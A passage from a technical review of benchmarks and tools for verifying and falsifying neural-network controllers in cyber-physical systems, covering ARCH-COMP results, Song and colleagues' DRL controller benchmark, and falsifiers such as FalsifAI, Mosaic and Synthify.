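| NNV (2025) | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 17 |

Together, the tools fully verified 14 instances and falsified seven: the airplane, one of the two double pendulums and five variants of VerticalCAS. Spacecraft docking and the full version of CartPole remained unsolved in both years.

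The CartPole result fits the interval example. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 control steps, ten times as many as in any other benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues also name this high frequency as a likely cause. CORA verified CartPole after its team reduced each of the initial set's four ranges to 40% of its length, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume.

For docking, they attribute the difficulty to the requirement, which is the only nonlinear one in the competition. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.002054 · d, where d is its distance from the target. The choice of initial states may matter just as much. In the most difficult corner of the initial set, the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 when the limit is 0.403, so a computed set that is even slightly too large exceeds the limit. JuliaReach could prove the requirement once its team halved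 the range of initial velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198. CORA's team also reports that the computed set grew enormously over the 40 seconds.

The training method can make a controller much easier to verify. The navigation benchmark has two networks of the same size, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained on sets of states instead of single points. In 2026, CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the other. JuliaReach could verify only the network trained on sets.

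The verdicts also depend on details of the set-up. In the benchmarks, the network reads the state at intervals, but immrax models it as reacting continuously. For the single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other tools proved the sampled version safe. Both verdicts can be right because they concern different systems. The results also list a disagreement for attitude control, but according to the accompanying text in both years, immrax verified that benchmark, so it is unclear what the tool found.

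VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend, and its original requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose in response. Most teams simplified this by using either the middle acceleration or the worst one throughout. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, the aircraft stays safe with the middle acceleration but not with the worst. Verifying safety for the middle acceleration therefore doesn't prove the original requirement, which the system violates at this climb rate.

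The names of the two double-pendulum controllers are misleading too. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all falsified the "more robust" controller. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the "less robust" one, while CORA's result was inconclusive. The "more robust" controller had to meet tighter limits, so these results do not show that it is the worse of the two.

Progress on the suite has slowed. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), results improved that year and some tools became up to ten times faster. In 2025 the tools verified just one more instance than the year before, and in 2026 they mainly got faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. All tools run on the same server, which makes their times easier to compare, though teams still adjust their settings to each benchmark.

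### Small systems and proofs

The obvious criticism of these benchmarks is that they are small and far from industrial practice. Sasaki and colleagues themselves call the network architectures "fairly simple", with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools that check a network without a plant can handle larger ones. Akinwande and colleagues write that current tools cannot handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems.

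These small systems are usually defended as the only ones that allow proofs. A proof covers infinitely many initial states, which, as Xie and Alanwar note, no finite number of simulations can do. A verified result on a small model may be more useful to a safety engineer than a failed search for violations on a realistic one.

This defence is convincing for the plant, because tools cannot propagate sets without equations, and lookup tables and switching logic make the sets harder to control. It is less convincing for network size. The developers of CROWN-Reach say that their method for bounding networks scales to very large ones, and the competition could include a few benchmarks that today's tools cannot solve. Only two instances in the present suite are unsolved, which leaves little room to measure progress. Sasaki and colleagues also call for larger networks, richer plants and harder requirements.

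The proofs cover only small sets of initial states. The unicycle's starting position is fixed to within 0.05 in each direction, and its angle to within 0.01. For the quadrotor, JuliaReach could verify only initial ranges one hundredth as long as the original ones. This reduction applies to six variables, so the proof covers a trillionth of the original volume. Such a proof is sound, but it provides little information about how the controller behaves in the rest of its operating range. A falsifier can search that whole range.

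### Two communities

The AINNCS tools look for violations mostly in simple ways. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and CROWN-Reach samples the initial states. JuliaReach starts from a chosen point, such as the corner of the initial set where every variable has its highest value. These methods were enough for the seven falsified instances, all of which took CORA and CROWN-Reach less than seven seconds. Because these violations are easy to find, they are weak evidence of how well a search guided by robustness would work on neural controllers.

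Judging by the competition, one community tried to prove neural controllers safe, while another developed falsifiers and tested them mainly on traditional controllers. The two met at the same workshop but used different test systems. A reachability tool cannot easily handle the transmission or the steam condenser, but a falsifier could run on any of the 12 AINNCS systems because it only needs to simulate them. This would test falsifiers on neural controllers, but not on the lookup tables, switching logic and large Simulink models that falsifiers can handle and reachability tools mostly cannot.

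## The first public benchmark of industrial systems with learned controllers, 2021 to 2022

Until 2022, researchers who wanted to try a falsifier on neural controllers had little more than the falsification suite's magnet and condenser and the small plants of AINNCS. Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) added a larger collection. They took nine Simulink models with traditional controllers, trained DRL controllers as replacements and published both versions of each model, which differ only in the controller. They also measured how well the controllers perform, ran falsifiers on them and tried combining two controllers in one system.

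### Choosing nine systems

Song and colleagues looked for candidates in MathWorks toolboxes and in research papers, mainly those of the ARCH workshop. They listed about fifty and applied four criteria.

- Open source: they had to be able to remove the controller and insert another.
- Documentation: a DRL reward has to express what the system should do, which is hard to work out from a bare model.
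- Complexity: the system had to be about as complex as industrial ones. They set no threshold for this.
- Simulink: a single platform, widely used in industry, allowed them to treat all the systems alike.

They also dropped models in which the controller played a minor part, such as demonstrations of sensor fusion. The rejected models included the automatic transmission, the F-16 and the levitating magnet with its neural controller.

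| System | Domain | Task | Traditional controller | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Driving assistance | Keep a safe distance from the car in front | MPC | 297 |
| Lane keeping | Driving assistance | Stay in the centre of the lane | MPC | 427 |
| Parking | Driving assistance | Park on a target spot | MPC | 224 |
| Chemical reactor | Chemical reactors | Move to a new conversion rate | MPC | 316 |
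| Rocket landing | Aerospace | Land on a target | MPC | 175 |
| Fuel control | Powertrain | Hold the air-to-fuel ratio | PI and feedforward | 281 |
| Wind turbine | Power grid | Hold key components at demanded values | PID and lookup table | 161 |
| Steam condenser | Thermal systems | Hold the pressure | PID | 56 |
| Water tank | Water storage | Hold the water level | PID | 919 |

In lane keeping, the controller steers the car, and the external inputs are the car's speed and its initial position and angle in the lane. In parking, the controller sets both speed and steering angle, and the only external input is the car's starting position in a garage with six parked cars and other obstacles. The rocket is a disc with two thrusters and has 15 seconds to land. Its only external input is also its starting position.

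The reactor's controller adjusts the coolant temperature to keep a reagent's concentration at a target value that changes during the run, while an external signal disturbs the reaction. The wind turbine must handle changing wind speeds. In the water tank, the controller sets a pump's voltage so that the water level follows a varying reference.

Six of the nine models are MathWorks examples. The fuel controller comes from Toyota, and the turbine and the condenser come from research papers. Those three plants were already in the falsification suite, but the competition's condenser has a recurrent neural network instead of the PID controller in Song and colleagues' version.

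The number of blocks, which researchers often use to measure complexity, is misleading here. The water tank has the most blocks, but its plant is a single tank with a pump and its controller is a single feedback loop. The condenser has fewer blocks than the transmission, 56 compared with 69.

### Training the replacements

Song and colleagues first identified the signals each traditional controller receives and the commands it issues, so that a network could use the same inputs and outputs. In the cruise control, the network receives the speed set by the driver, the car's own speed, the gap and relative speed between the two cars, and the current safe distance, and it outputs an acceleration. The network has four hidden layers with 512 neurons in all, within the range of the AINNCS networks. For this system at least, the plant would be harder for a reachability tool to analyze than the network.

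The reward has to turn the purpose of the system into a score for every time step. A tutorial on the same car model that Song and colleagues used, MathWorks' *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control*, gives this formula:

r_t = −(0.1 · e_t² + u_{t−1}²) + M_t

Here e_t is the difference between the reference speed and the car's actual speed, and u_{t−1} is the previous acceleration command. M_t is 1 if e_t² is at most 0.25, and 0 otherwise. The reference speed is the driver's chosen speed when the gap to the car in front is large enough. Otherwise it is the lower of the driver's chosen speed and the speed of the car in front.

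The tutorial's formula contains no direct penalty for driving too close. The safe distance is 10 metres plus 1.4 times the car's speed in metres per second, or 45 metres at 25 metres per second. Suppose two cars travel at 25 metres per second, only 20 metres apart, and the driver of the rear car has chosen a speed of 30. The reference speed is then 25, so e and u are both zero, and the rear car earns the full reward of 1 at every step while violating the safety requirement. Song and colleagues' reward does penalise driving closer than the safe distance, but training still weighs this penalty against the bonus for a speed close to the target. With either formula, a controller can earn a high reward and still violate the requirement that a falsifier checks.

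In the steam condenser, the error that remains once the pressure settles is small and hardly affects the reward. Song and colleagues therefore amplified the error near the steady state so that the network kept learning to reduce it.

They trained networks with five standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO, A2C and SAC) and varied the network structures and rewards. They kept only the 23 controllers that performed competitively, ranging from one for the rocket to four for lane keeping. In the wind turbine, they replaced only the lookup table that sets the generator's torque. The traditional PID controller for the blade angle apparently stayed in place.

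### Performance on random inputs

The first experiment compared the controllers on 100 random inputs. Song and colleagues took the requirements from each system's documentation and sorted them into five types. For the cruise control, they are:

- hard safety, always[0,50] (gap ≥ safe distance);
- soft safety, always[0,50] (speed ≤ set speed), where they also measured the average and the largest excess;
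- steady state, eventually[0,50] always[0,40] (gap ≥ safe distance + 0.2), where they measured the share of time in which the inner condition held;
- resilience, always[0,50] (gap < safe distance + 0.2 → eventually[0,1] (gap ≥ safe distance + 0.2));
- liveness, eventually[0,50] (speed ≥ 1).

The last type detects controllers that are safe but useless because they do nothing. For example, a controller can keep a car at a safe distance from the car in front by never moving it.

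The next table shows in how many systems Song and colleagues judged each kind of controller to perform well. Not every type of requirement applies to every system. If a system has several neural controllers, a good result may come from only one of them.

| Measure | Systems | Traditional good | Neural good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Soft safety, average error | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Soft safety, largest error | 9 | 5 | 6 |
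| Steady state | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Resilience | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Liveness | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The traditional controllers failed on hard safety in the condenser and the water tank, where the PID output oscillated and briefly overshot the limit. The neural controllers were weak on hard safety in parking, rocket landing and the wind turbine. Song and colleagues suggest that a single DRL controller struggles when it must issue several commands or meet many requirements at once, because a reward for one goal can overshadow the others.

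The systems fit this explanation fairly well. Parking and rocket landing are the only two in which the controller issues two commands, and the turbine has limits on its blade angle, rotor speed and torque. But these systems may just need more training or a better reward. Most of the DRL algorithms produced no acceptable controller for the rocket.

### The falsifiers on both versions

In the second experiment, Song and colleagues ran four search algorithms from two falsifiers: Global Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES from Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart) from S-TaLiRo. Each algorithm made 30 attempts on each of the nine traditional and 23 neural controllers, with at most 300 simulations per attempt. The four algorithms made 3,840 attempts in total.

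The tests covered only the hard safety requirements. The four numbers in each cell show how many of 30 attempts succeeded with Nelder-Mead, CMA-ES, simulated annealing and SOAR, in that order. "None" means that all four algorithms failed in every attempt.

| System | Hard safety requirement | Traditional | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Gap at least the safe distance, 0–50 s | 3, 16, 2, 0 | DDPG: 1, 0, 1, 0; TD3: 25, 16, 0, 0; SAC: 1, 9, 1, 0 |
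| Lane keeping | At most 0.85 m off centre, 0–15 s | 30, 27, 24, 30 | DDPG: none; PPO: 30, 28, 29, 30; A2C: 30, 30, 29, 30; SAC: 30, 28, 30, 30 |
| Parking | At most 1 m off the path, 0–12 s | None | DDPG and TD3: 30, 30, 30, 30 each |
| Chemical reactor | Concentration error at most 0.5, 25–30 s | 28, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG, PPO and TD3: none |
| Rocket landing | Within 0.5 m of the target, 14.8–15 s | 20, 16, 13, 9 | DDPG: 30, 30, 30, 30 |
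| Fuel control | Air-to-fuel error at most 20%, 0–30 s | 0, 0, 9, 11 | DDPG: none; PPO: 30, 10, 0, 0; A2C: 30, 4, 0, 0 |
| Wind turbine | Blade angle at most 14.2, 30–630 s | 30, 0, 20, 30 | DDPG and PPO: none |
| Steam condenser | Pressure error at most 0.5, 30–35 s | 30, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG, PPO and A2C: none |
| Water tank | Level error at most 0.2 in three one-second windows | 30, 30, 30, 30 | DDPG and TD3: none |

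Together, the algorithms falsified eight of the nine traditional controllers but only 11 of the 23 neural ones. Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsifiers do not work well enough on AI-enabled systems and that the field needs methods that account for the network's structure.

The numbers may also reflect that many of the neural controllers are better. The project's web page on the experiment, *RQ2*, treats the unfalsified reactor controllers partly as evidence of good performance, but it also suggests that neural controllers produce behavior with more local minima, which makes the search harder. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, because nobody knows whether the 12 unfalsified controllers have faults.

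The 11 neural controllers with known violations are more informative, because an algorithm that found no violation in one of them must have missed one. Across the 44 combinations of four algorithms and 11 controllers, the algorithm failed in all 30 attempts in nine cases, a miss rate of about 20%. For the eight falsified traditional controllers, this happened in four of 32 combinations, or about 13%. All nine neural misses occurred in two systems, the cruise control and fuel control. This is weak evidence that neural controllers are harder to falsify.

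Nelder-Mead found a violation in all 11 of these neural controllers, though in only one of 30 attempts for two of them. The only falsifiable controller it missed was Toyota's traditional fuel controller, on which both S-TaLiRo algorithms succeeded and both Breach algorithms failed. The results were reversed on the PPO and A2C versions of the same system. How well the algorithm suited the system seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the controller was neural.

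Song and colleagues also point out that each of the four algorithms missed at least one falsifiable system, and they write that this proves the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem is a mathematical result that all search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so an experiment can illustrate it but not prove it. Still, someone who had used only one of the four algorithms would have missed violations that another found.

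### Inconsistencies between the experiments

Some of the high success rates are not evidence of effective search. For the traditional condenser, both neural parking controllers, and the neural rocket controller, every attempt succeeded on its first simulation, before any algorithm had a robustness value to guide it. Song and colleagues write that they ran the falsifiers only on systems that had never violated hard safety in the random tests, but the table includes the traditional condenser and water tank, which had failed those tests.

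The lane-keeping results are better evidence for guided search. The traditional controller met its safety requirement on all 100 random inputs, but the falsifiers found a violation in 111 of 120 attempts. SOAR needed about 31 simulations on average.

The wind turbine results are hard to reconcile. In the random tests, the neural controllers did worse than the traditional one on hard safety, so some of the 100 inputs must have caused violations. But the falsifiers found no violations in 240 attempts on the two neural versions, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The controllers, the input ranges or the way of checking the requirement may have differed between the experiments. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the two turbine controllers are poor examples of systems that resist falsification.

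Requirements also differ from those of other benchmarks for the same plant. For fuel control, Song and colleagues allow an error of 20%. S-TaLiRo found a violation of this limit, although it failed to find one for a 5% limit in the original Toyota study. This may be because Song and colleagues' requirement applies from time zero, while the Toyota requirement applies only after the engine's start-up phase.

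### Two controllers in one system

In the third experiment, Song and colleagues built hybrid controllers for four systems. One kind picks at random between two controllers, every 0.1 seconds or every second. Another averages the two controllers' commands. The third, called scenario-dependent, switches according to the state of the system. For example, the cruise control system uses the DDPG controller when the gap is above a threshold and the traditional controller when it is smaller.

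The table shows how many of the four algorithms' 120 total attempts succeeded under the same hard safety requirements. The water tank combines two neural controllers because its PID controller performed very badly.

| System | Traditional alone | Neural alone | Scenario-dependent | Random, 0.1 s | Random, 1 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Fuel control | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 59 | 0 |
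| Chemical reactor | 118 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 90 | 1 |
| Water tank | 120 | 0 (both) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Song and colleagues recommend scenario-dependent hybrid controllers, which did best in most cases when they counted measures such as average error as well as hard safety. On hard safety alone, no hybrid had fewer violations than the neural controller it contained. In the cruise control, the scenario-dependent hybrid was the easiest of the four controllers to falsify, perhaps because it switches to the more easily falsified controller just when the cars are close together.

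Switching between controllers at random every second was often dangerous. In fuel control, the falsifiers succeeded far more often against the hybrid than against either controller alone, so combining two controllers can create violations that are rare or absent in both. Hybrids may still be a worthwhile way to balance accuracy against safety, but the switching rule needs as much testing as the controllers.

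### What "industry-level" can mean

Song and colleagues say their collection is, as far as they know, the first public benchmark of "industry-level CPS with AI controllers". Whether it was the first depends on what "industry-level" means.

The neural controllers are not industrial products. Song and colleagues trained them all and selected the ones that worked well, so the results also depend on how much effort they put into each system. With a different reward or more training time, another group might have produced a rocket controller that lands safely or a reactor controller that fails.

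Most of the traditional controllers come from examples that a software vendor wrote to teach its tools, and none are products. The condenser's PID controller broke its pressure limit on the first simulation of every attempt, so nobody seems to have tuned it for that limit. A neural controller trained with the requirements in mind has an advantage over a controller like that. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how DRL would do against a controller that an engineering team had refined for years.

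The word "industrial" better fits an earlier benchmark. Nejati, Gaaloul and colleagues, two of whom worked at the company QRA, presented a benchmark of industrial Simulink models in *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations in Simulink Models* (2019). By that standard, Song and colleagues' benchmark can be called "industry-level" only in the sense that its plants come from fields where industry uses such controllers, that engineers model them in Simulink, and that they are more realistic than toy problems such as balancing a pole on a cart, and even this description fits the water tank poorly.

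Song and colleagues could reply that without substitutes there would be no public benchmark, because companies do not release their models. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues made a similar compromise with Volvo's requirements. A substitute can also have an advantage, because the benchmark provides both a traditional and a neural controller for the same plant, which a company would rarely have.

This reply convincingly defends the benchmark's usefulness. A falsifier that misses a known violation in a substitute has a real weakness, wherever the model came from. But the reply does not justify conclusions about how often neural controllers in industry fail, or whether they are safer than traditional ones. Those conclusions would require evidence that the substitutes resemble industrial controllers in the relevant respects. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to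 other systems.

The claim to be first also depends on how it is qualified. In 2019, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues had already proposed test systems with neural controllers in *Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, with Simulink models and a public repository. These systems use feedforward networks chosen to suit verification tools. Song and colleagues knew of the AINNCS benchmarks and considered them fewer and simpler than their own. Their collection was new because it covered several industrial fields with DRL controllers and paired these with traditional controllers.

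### Availability

The project's website, *AI-Enabled CPS Benchmark*, describes the systems, the training and the experiments in more detail than the paper. According to its *Replication Package* page, a public GitHub repository contains the nine models with their traditional controllers, the trained networks, both falsifiers and scripts for repeating the experiments. Users can run the trained networks or train new ones.

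The instructions use scripts in MATLAB's .p format, which users can run but not read, so inconsistencies such as the one in the wind turbine results are harder to check. The models also depend on commercial software that changes over time. Neither web page gives a version history, a date for the last update, or any other clear sign that someone maintains the benchmark.

Researchers have nevertheless continued to use the benchmark. Lyu, co-first author of the paper with Song, based a 2023 research plan on the nine systems and listed better testing and the repair of faulty controllers as the next steps. Developers of later falsifiers tested their tools on the systems, and Yusuf and Gaaloul reused some of them in their 2025 comparison.

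## Falsifiers designed for neural controllers, 2019 to 2024

Song and colleagues concluded from their experiments that cyber-physical systems need testing methods that take the neural network into account. One such method, based on gradients, already existed. By 2024, other researchers had tried measuring neuron activity, building a simplified model of the system, and replacing the network with a program that takes less compute to run. Each new tool outperformed a general-purpose falsifier in its developers' experiments, but the developers used different systems and compared their tools with different falsifiers.

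### Following the gradient

A black-box falsifier gets one robustness value from each simulation. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, also compute the direction in which to change the input to lower that value. They presented the method at a conference in 2019. It is "gray-box" because it needs only linearizations, which are straight-line approximations of the whole loop around particular states, and not the plant's equations or the network's architecture. Simulink can compute these linearizations from a model block by block.

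1. Simulate the current input. The monitor returns the robustness, the critical time t\* at which the run comes closest to a violation, and the critical point z\*, the state it would have to reach at that time.
2. Linearize the loop at several moments up to t\*. This gives ẋ = A(t)x + B(t)w, where x is the state and w the input.
3. Set λ(t\*) = x(t\*) − z\* and compute λ backwards in time from λ̇ = −A(t)ᵀλ. The value of λ at an earlier moment shows how a small change in the state at that moment would affect the remaining distance at t\*.
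4. Change the input by −h · B(t)ᵀλ(t) and the initial state by −h · λ(0), where h is the step size, and clip both to their permitted ranges.
5. Simulate again. If the robustness has fallen, keep the change and increase h. Otherwise, try a smaller step.

As an invented example, suppose the loop is ẋ = −x + w and x must stay below 1. A run comes closest to the limit at two seconds, when x = 0.8. Then λ is −0.2 at two seconds, about −0.074 at one second and −0.027 at the start. The method raises the input by 0.2h at two seconds but by only 0.027h at the start, because the effect of an early change has mostly decayed by two seconds.

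The method requires smooth activation functions, so it would need an extension for networks with ReLU, a popular activation function with a kink at zero. It works for recurrent networks, whose internal values become part of the state x.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos tried the gradient search on two systems whose networks had learned to imitate existing controllers. The first is a small invented system with two state variables. The search found a violation there, but its robustness was −0.00000077, so close to zero that a different numerical solver might not reproduce the violation.

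The second is the steam condenser with a recurrent network that the falsification competition later adopted. Its pressure band is 0.5 wide, so the robustness cannot exceed 0.25. Starting from a constant steam flow, the gradient search reduced the robustness from 0.206 to 0.0003 but did not find a violation. Two other constant flows gave similar results. One reason may be that the method minimises the distance to the edge of the band, so its corrections shrink as the pressure approaches that edge.

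Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combined the gradient search with one of two global searches from S-TaLiRo, uniform random sampling or simulated annealing. They switched to the gradient search whenever the global search went 50 samples (random sampling) or 30 samples (annealing) without improvement. They ran each combination 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run.

| Search on the condenser | Runs with a violation | Average lowest robustness | Average time | Average simulations |
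|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0 of 50 | 0.0843 | Over 60 s | 600 |
| Simulated annealing | 0 of 50 | 0.0503 | Over 60 s | 600 |
| Random sampling with gradients | 50 of 50 | −0.0018 | 15.8 s | 87 |
| Annealing with gradients | 50 of 50 | −0.0016 | 13.1 s | 62 |

The gradient versions took about twice as long per simulation, presumably because of the linearization, but they needed far fewer simulations. The result is clear for this system, though the case is favourable because the violations are shallow and apparently rare. On average, the pressure left its band by less than 0.4% of the band's width.

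The review *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) called the framework effective but regretted that the case studies did not compare it with an earlier method by Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, which analyses the learned component separately from the rest of the system. In the 2020 competition, the S-TaLiRo team combined a local search of this kind with annealing for the condenser variant in which teams choose the shape of the input, and used another algorithm for everything else (Ernst, 2020, in *ARCH-COMP 2020*). In 2026 no competing tool reported a violation of the condenser's requirement, although every gradient run in the 2018 experiment had found one. The competing tools may have searched simpler input shapes, while the gradient method can change the steam flow at any moment.

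### Neuron coverage over time

*FalsifAI*, which Zhang, Lyu and colleagues first published in 2022, uses the network's internal activity to guide its search. It adapts the idea of coverage from software testing, where coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests have run. The equivalent for a network is neuron coverage, which in its basic form counts a neuron as covered once its output has exceeded a threshold in some test. Low coverage suggests that the tests have missed part of what the network can do.

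A controller runs its network many times in a single simulation, so Zhang and colleagues defined eight criteria that take time into account.

- Two criteria apply to a single instant: the neuron's output exceeds a threshold, or the neuron is among the k most active.
- Two others require the same conditions to hold for a given duration.
- Another two require the output to rise, or fall, by more than a set amount within an interval.
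- The last two require a steady rise or a steady fall throughout an interval.

Suppose a neuron outputs 0.6 at every step of one run, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 over the steps of another. With a threshold of 0.5, both runs cover the neuron, whether the criterion requires its output to be above the threshold for one step or for two in a row. Only the second run covers it under a criterion that requires a rise of 0.4 within one step.

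*Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) and the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describe the search as two nested loops.

1. The outer loop keeps a queue of promising input signals and takes the one at the front.
2. The inner loop starts from this signal and tries neighboring signals with lower robustness, as an ordinary falsifier does.
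3. If the robustness becomes negative, the search stops with a counterexample.
4. If a signal does not violate the requirement but increases coverage, it joins the queue as a later starting point.

The inner loop can get stuck in a local minimum of the robustness function. New entries in the queue let it start from points where the network behaved differently.

Zhang and colleagues tested FalsifAI on cruise control, fuel control and a DC-DC converter, using six requirements and 18 networks. The *FalsifAI* repository contains a training dataset and a traditional version of each system, which suggests that the networks learned from recorded behavior rather than by trial and error. The baselines were Breach, S-TaLiRo and a variant of FalsifAI guided by coverage of the input space. A falsifier succeeded if it found a violation in one of 30 attempts.

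On six neural cruise controllers, FalsifAI succeeded significantly more often than Breach and S-TaLiRo. Its advantage was less clear over the input-coverage variant, which spreads its tests over the possible input signals and ignores the neurons. Zhang and colleagues write that FalsifAI was "not always better", and Lyu describes its performance as close to or better than the variant's. If the variant does nearly as well, much of FalsifAI's advantage over Breach and S-TaLiRo must come from restarting in varied places, which would help with any controller.

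Zhang and colleagues report that neuron coverage guided the search better than input coverage across their experiments. Research on image classifiers gives reason for caution, however, because tests with higher neuron coverage were often no better at exposing errors, and sometimes worse. Later work adapted the eight criteria to locate the neurons responsible for a violation.

### Searching with an abstract model

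*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) builds a coarse model of the whole closed loop from simulations and uses it to pick starting points for the search. The model is a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and assigns probabilities to the states each action can lead to.

1. Simulate 20,000 random inputs and record the system's states, the controller's commands and the robustness.
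2. Compress each state into three numbers and divide the range of each number into ten intervals. This gives up to 1,000 cells, which become the states of the model.
3. Round the commands to whole numbers and count how often each one led from one cell to another. If 10 of 50 recorded departures from a cell with the same command ended in a particular cell, that transition has a probability of 0.2.
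4. Mark a cell as dangerous if the lowest robustness recorded in it is below a threshold. If robustness varies too much within a cell, train a classifier to separate the safe states from the unsafe ones.

The search then uses a queue, as FalsifAI does. It takes an input from the front, simulates it on the real system and improves it by hill climbing, trying small changes and keeping the better ones. For each input that does not violate the requirement, a model checker computes whether the system, from its state at the fifth second, has more than an 80% chance of reaching a dangerous cell within ten steps. If so, the input joins the queue. The abstract model is used only to choose which inputs to work on further, so every input must still be simulated on the real system. The procedure does not use the network's internals, so it would work equally well with a traditional controller.

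Xie and colleagues tested Mosaic on three of the plants that Song and colleagues had used, with nine neural controllers, some trained by DRL and some on data from traditional controllers. They combined these with five requirements to form 16 falsification problems and attempted each one 30 times with every method. The baselines were random sampling, Breach with its CMA-ES algorithm, and a variant of Mosaic that chooses its starting points at random instead of using the model. Xie and colleagues do not state a limit on simulations in their set-up, but Breach's successful attempts on one problem averaged 212 simulations, so the limit was at least that high.

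Mosaic did best in 13 of the 16 problems. The next table adds up the successes for 12 of them.

| Requirement | Attempts per method | Random | Breach | Variant without the model | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control: never too close (five controllers) | 150 | 23 | 31 | 64 | 75 |
| Cruise control: never too close for over 5 s (same five) | 150 | 1 | 55 | 48 | 69 |
| Fuel control: error below 10% (two controllers) | 60 | 14 | 13 | 29 | 27 |
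| Total | 360 | 38 | 99 | 141 | 171 |

Mosaic had 72 more successes than Breach. The variant of Mosaic without the model had 42 more than Breach, so the model helped, but less than the rest of the search procedure. On fuel control, the variant did slightly better than Mosaic.

The comparison also leaves out the 20,000 random simulations used to build the model, far more than any method used in a typical successful attempt. For most of the controllers, random sampling found violations of the requirement that the model is based on, usually after fewer than 100 simulations. The 20,000 runs therefore almost certainly contained violations too, so Mosaic's users would have had counterexamples before the search began. The model is easier to justify when users also need it for another purpose or when violations are very rare.

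Breach found violations of the second cruise-control requirement more often than of the first. This is puzzling, because any run that violates the second also violates the first. A gap that stays too small for five seconds is too small at the start of those five seconds. The second formula may guide the search better, or the settings may have differed. Three pairs of average times and simulation counts also appear twice in the results, under different requirements and methods, which looks like a copying error.

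Xie and colleagues write that random sampling never outperformed another method, but in their results it outperformed Breach on the DDPG reactor controller, finding a violation in all 30 attempts to Breach's 18. Song and colleagues had found no violation in their DDPG reactor controller with any of four algorithms, but they allowed a concentration error of 0.5, while Xie and colleagues allowed only 0.35. If both groups used the same network, this modest reduction in the allowed error was enough for random sampling to falsify, in every attempt, a controller that four algorithms had failed to falsify.

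The model can also serve as a safety monitor during operation. Every five seconds, the monitor checks the risk of reaching a dangerous cell and, if the risk is too high, hands control to the traditional controller. For one neural cruise controller, this raised the share of time with a safe gap from 51% to 98% but lowered the share of time at the right speed from 91% to 64%. In fuel control, the monitor made safety worse because the traditional controller was less safe than the neural ones it replaced.

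### The missing comparison with S-TaLiRo

Xie and colleagues claim that Mosaic has an advantage over "three state-of-the-art falsification techniques", but Breach is the only established tool among them. The other two are random sampling and a variant of Mosaic. The comparison omits S-TaLiRo. It also omits FalsifAI, which the paper cites, although FalsifAI's developers had also used cruise control and fuel control.

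It is unclear how much including S-TaLiRo would have changed the results, since it did worse than Breach on Song and colleagues' neural fuel controllers. The choice of algorithm within Breach may have mattered more. Xie and colleagues chose CMA-ES because a 2018 study had found it the most effective, but Nelder-Mead could have been a harder test for Mosaic because it was better at finding at least one violation in Song and colleagues' neural controllers.

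### A cheaper stand-in for the network

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) address two other problems in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*. The first is that neural controllers can be slow to run. In the systems they took from earlier work, the networks needed 4 to 50 times as long as simple linear controllers. The second arises when a requirement has several parts, such as a self-driving car having to keep its heading within 90° and stay within two metres of the centre of the road. If one part is easy to violate, a falsifier tends to report violations of that part repeatedly and neglect the others.

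Their tool, Synthify, is made for DRL controllers and works in two phases.

1. It synthesizes a short program that imitates the neural controller. The program contains one or a few linear controllers, each of which computes the command as a weighted sum of the state variables. The synthesis starts from a template with blanks and fills them in.
2. It selects one part of the requirement. With a small probability ε, it picks a part at random, and otherwise it picks the one that looks most promising so far.
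3. It connects the program to the plant in place of the network and searches for a violation of the selected part by simulated annealing.

Annealing accepts a worse input, one whose robustness is higher by Δ, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the temperature T decreases during the search. For Δ = 0.5, the probability is about 61% at T = 1 but less than 1% at T = 0.1, so the search becomes less likely to accept worse inputs as it proceeds.

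Because the program is only an approximation, an input that makes it break a requirement is a counterexample for the real system only if the neural controller also fails on that input.

Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo (also written PSY-TaLiRo), a Python tool related to S-TaLiRo, on eight public control systems. With the same number of falsification trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average, and it finished them 5.6 times as fast. In the same time, it found 7.8 times as many violations. It found a single violation 12.8 times as fast and covered 137.7% more parts of the requirements.

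These averages are relative to the baseline's performance, so a success rate that is 83.5% higher could mean 18 successes instead of 10, or 92 instead of 50. The averages also combine the effects of two ideas. Faster simulation explains why Synthify finds more violations per hour, but it cannot explain a higher success rate in the same number of trials. That gain must come from the way Synthify selects parts of the requirement, or from its linear stand-in being easier to search than the network.

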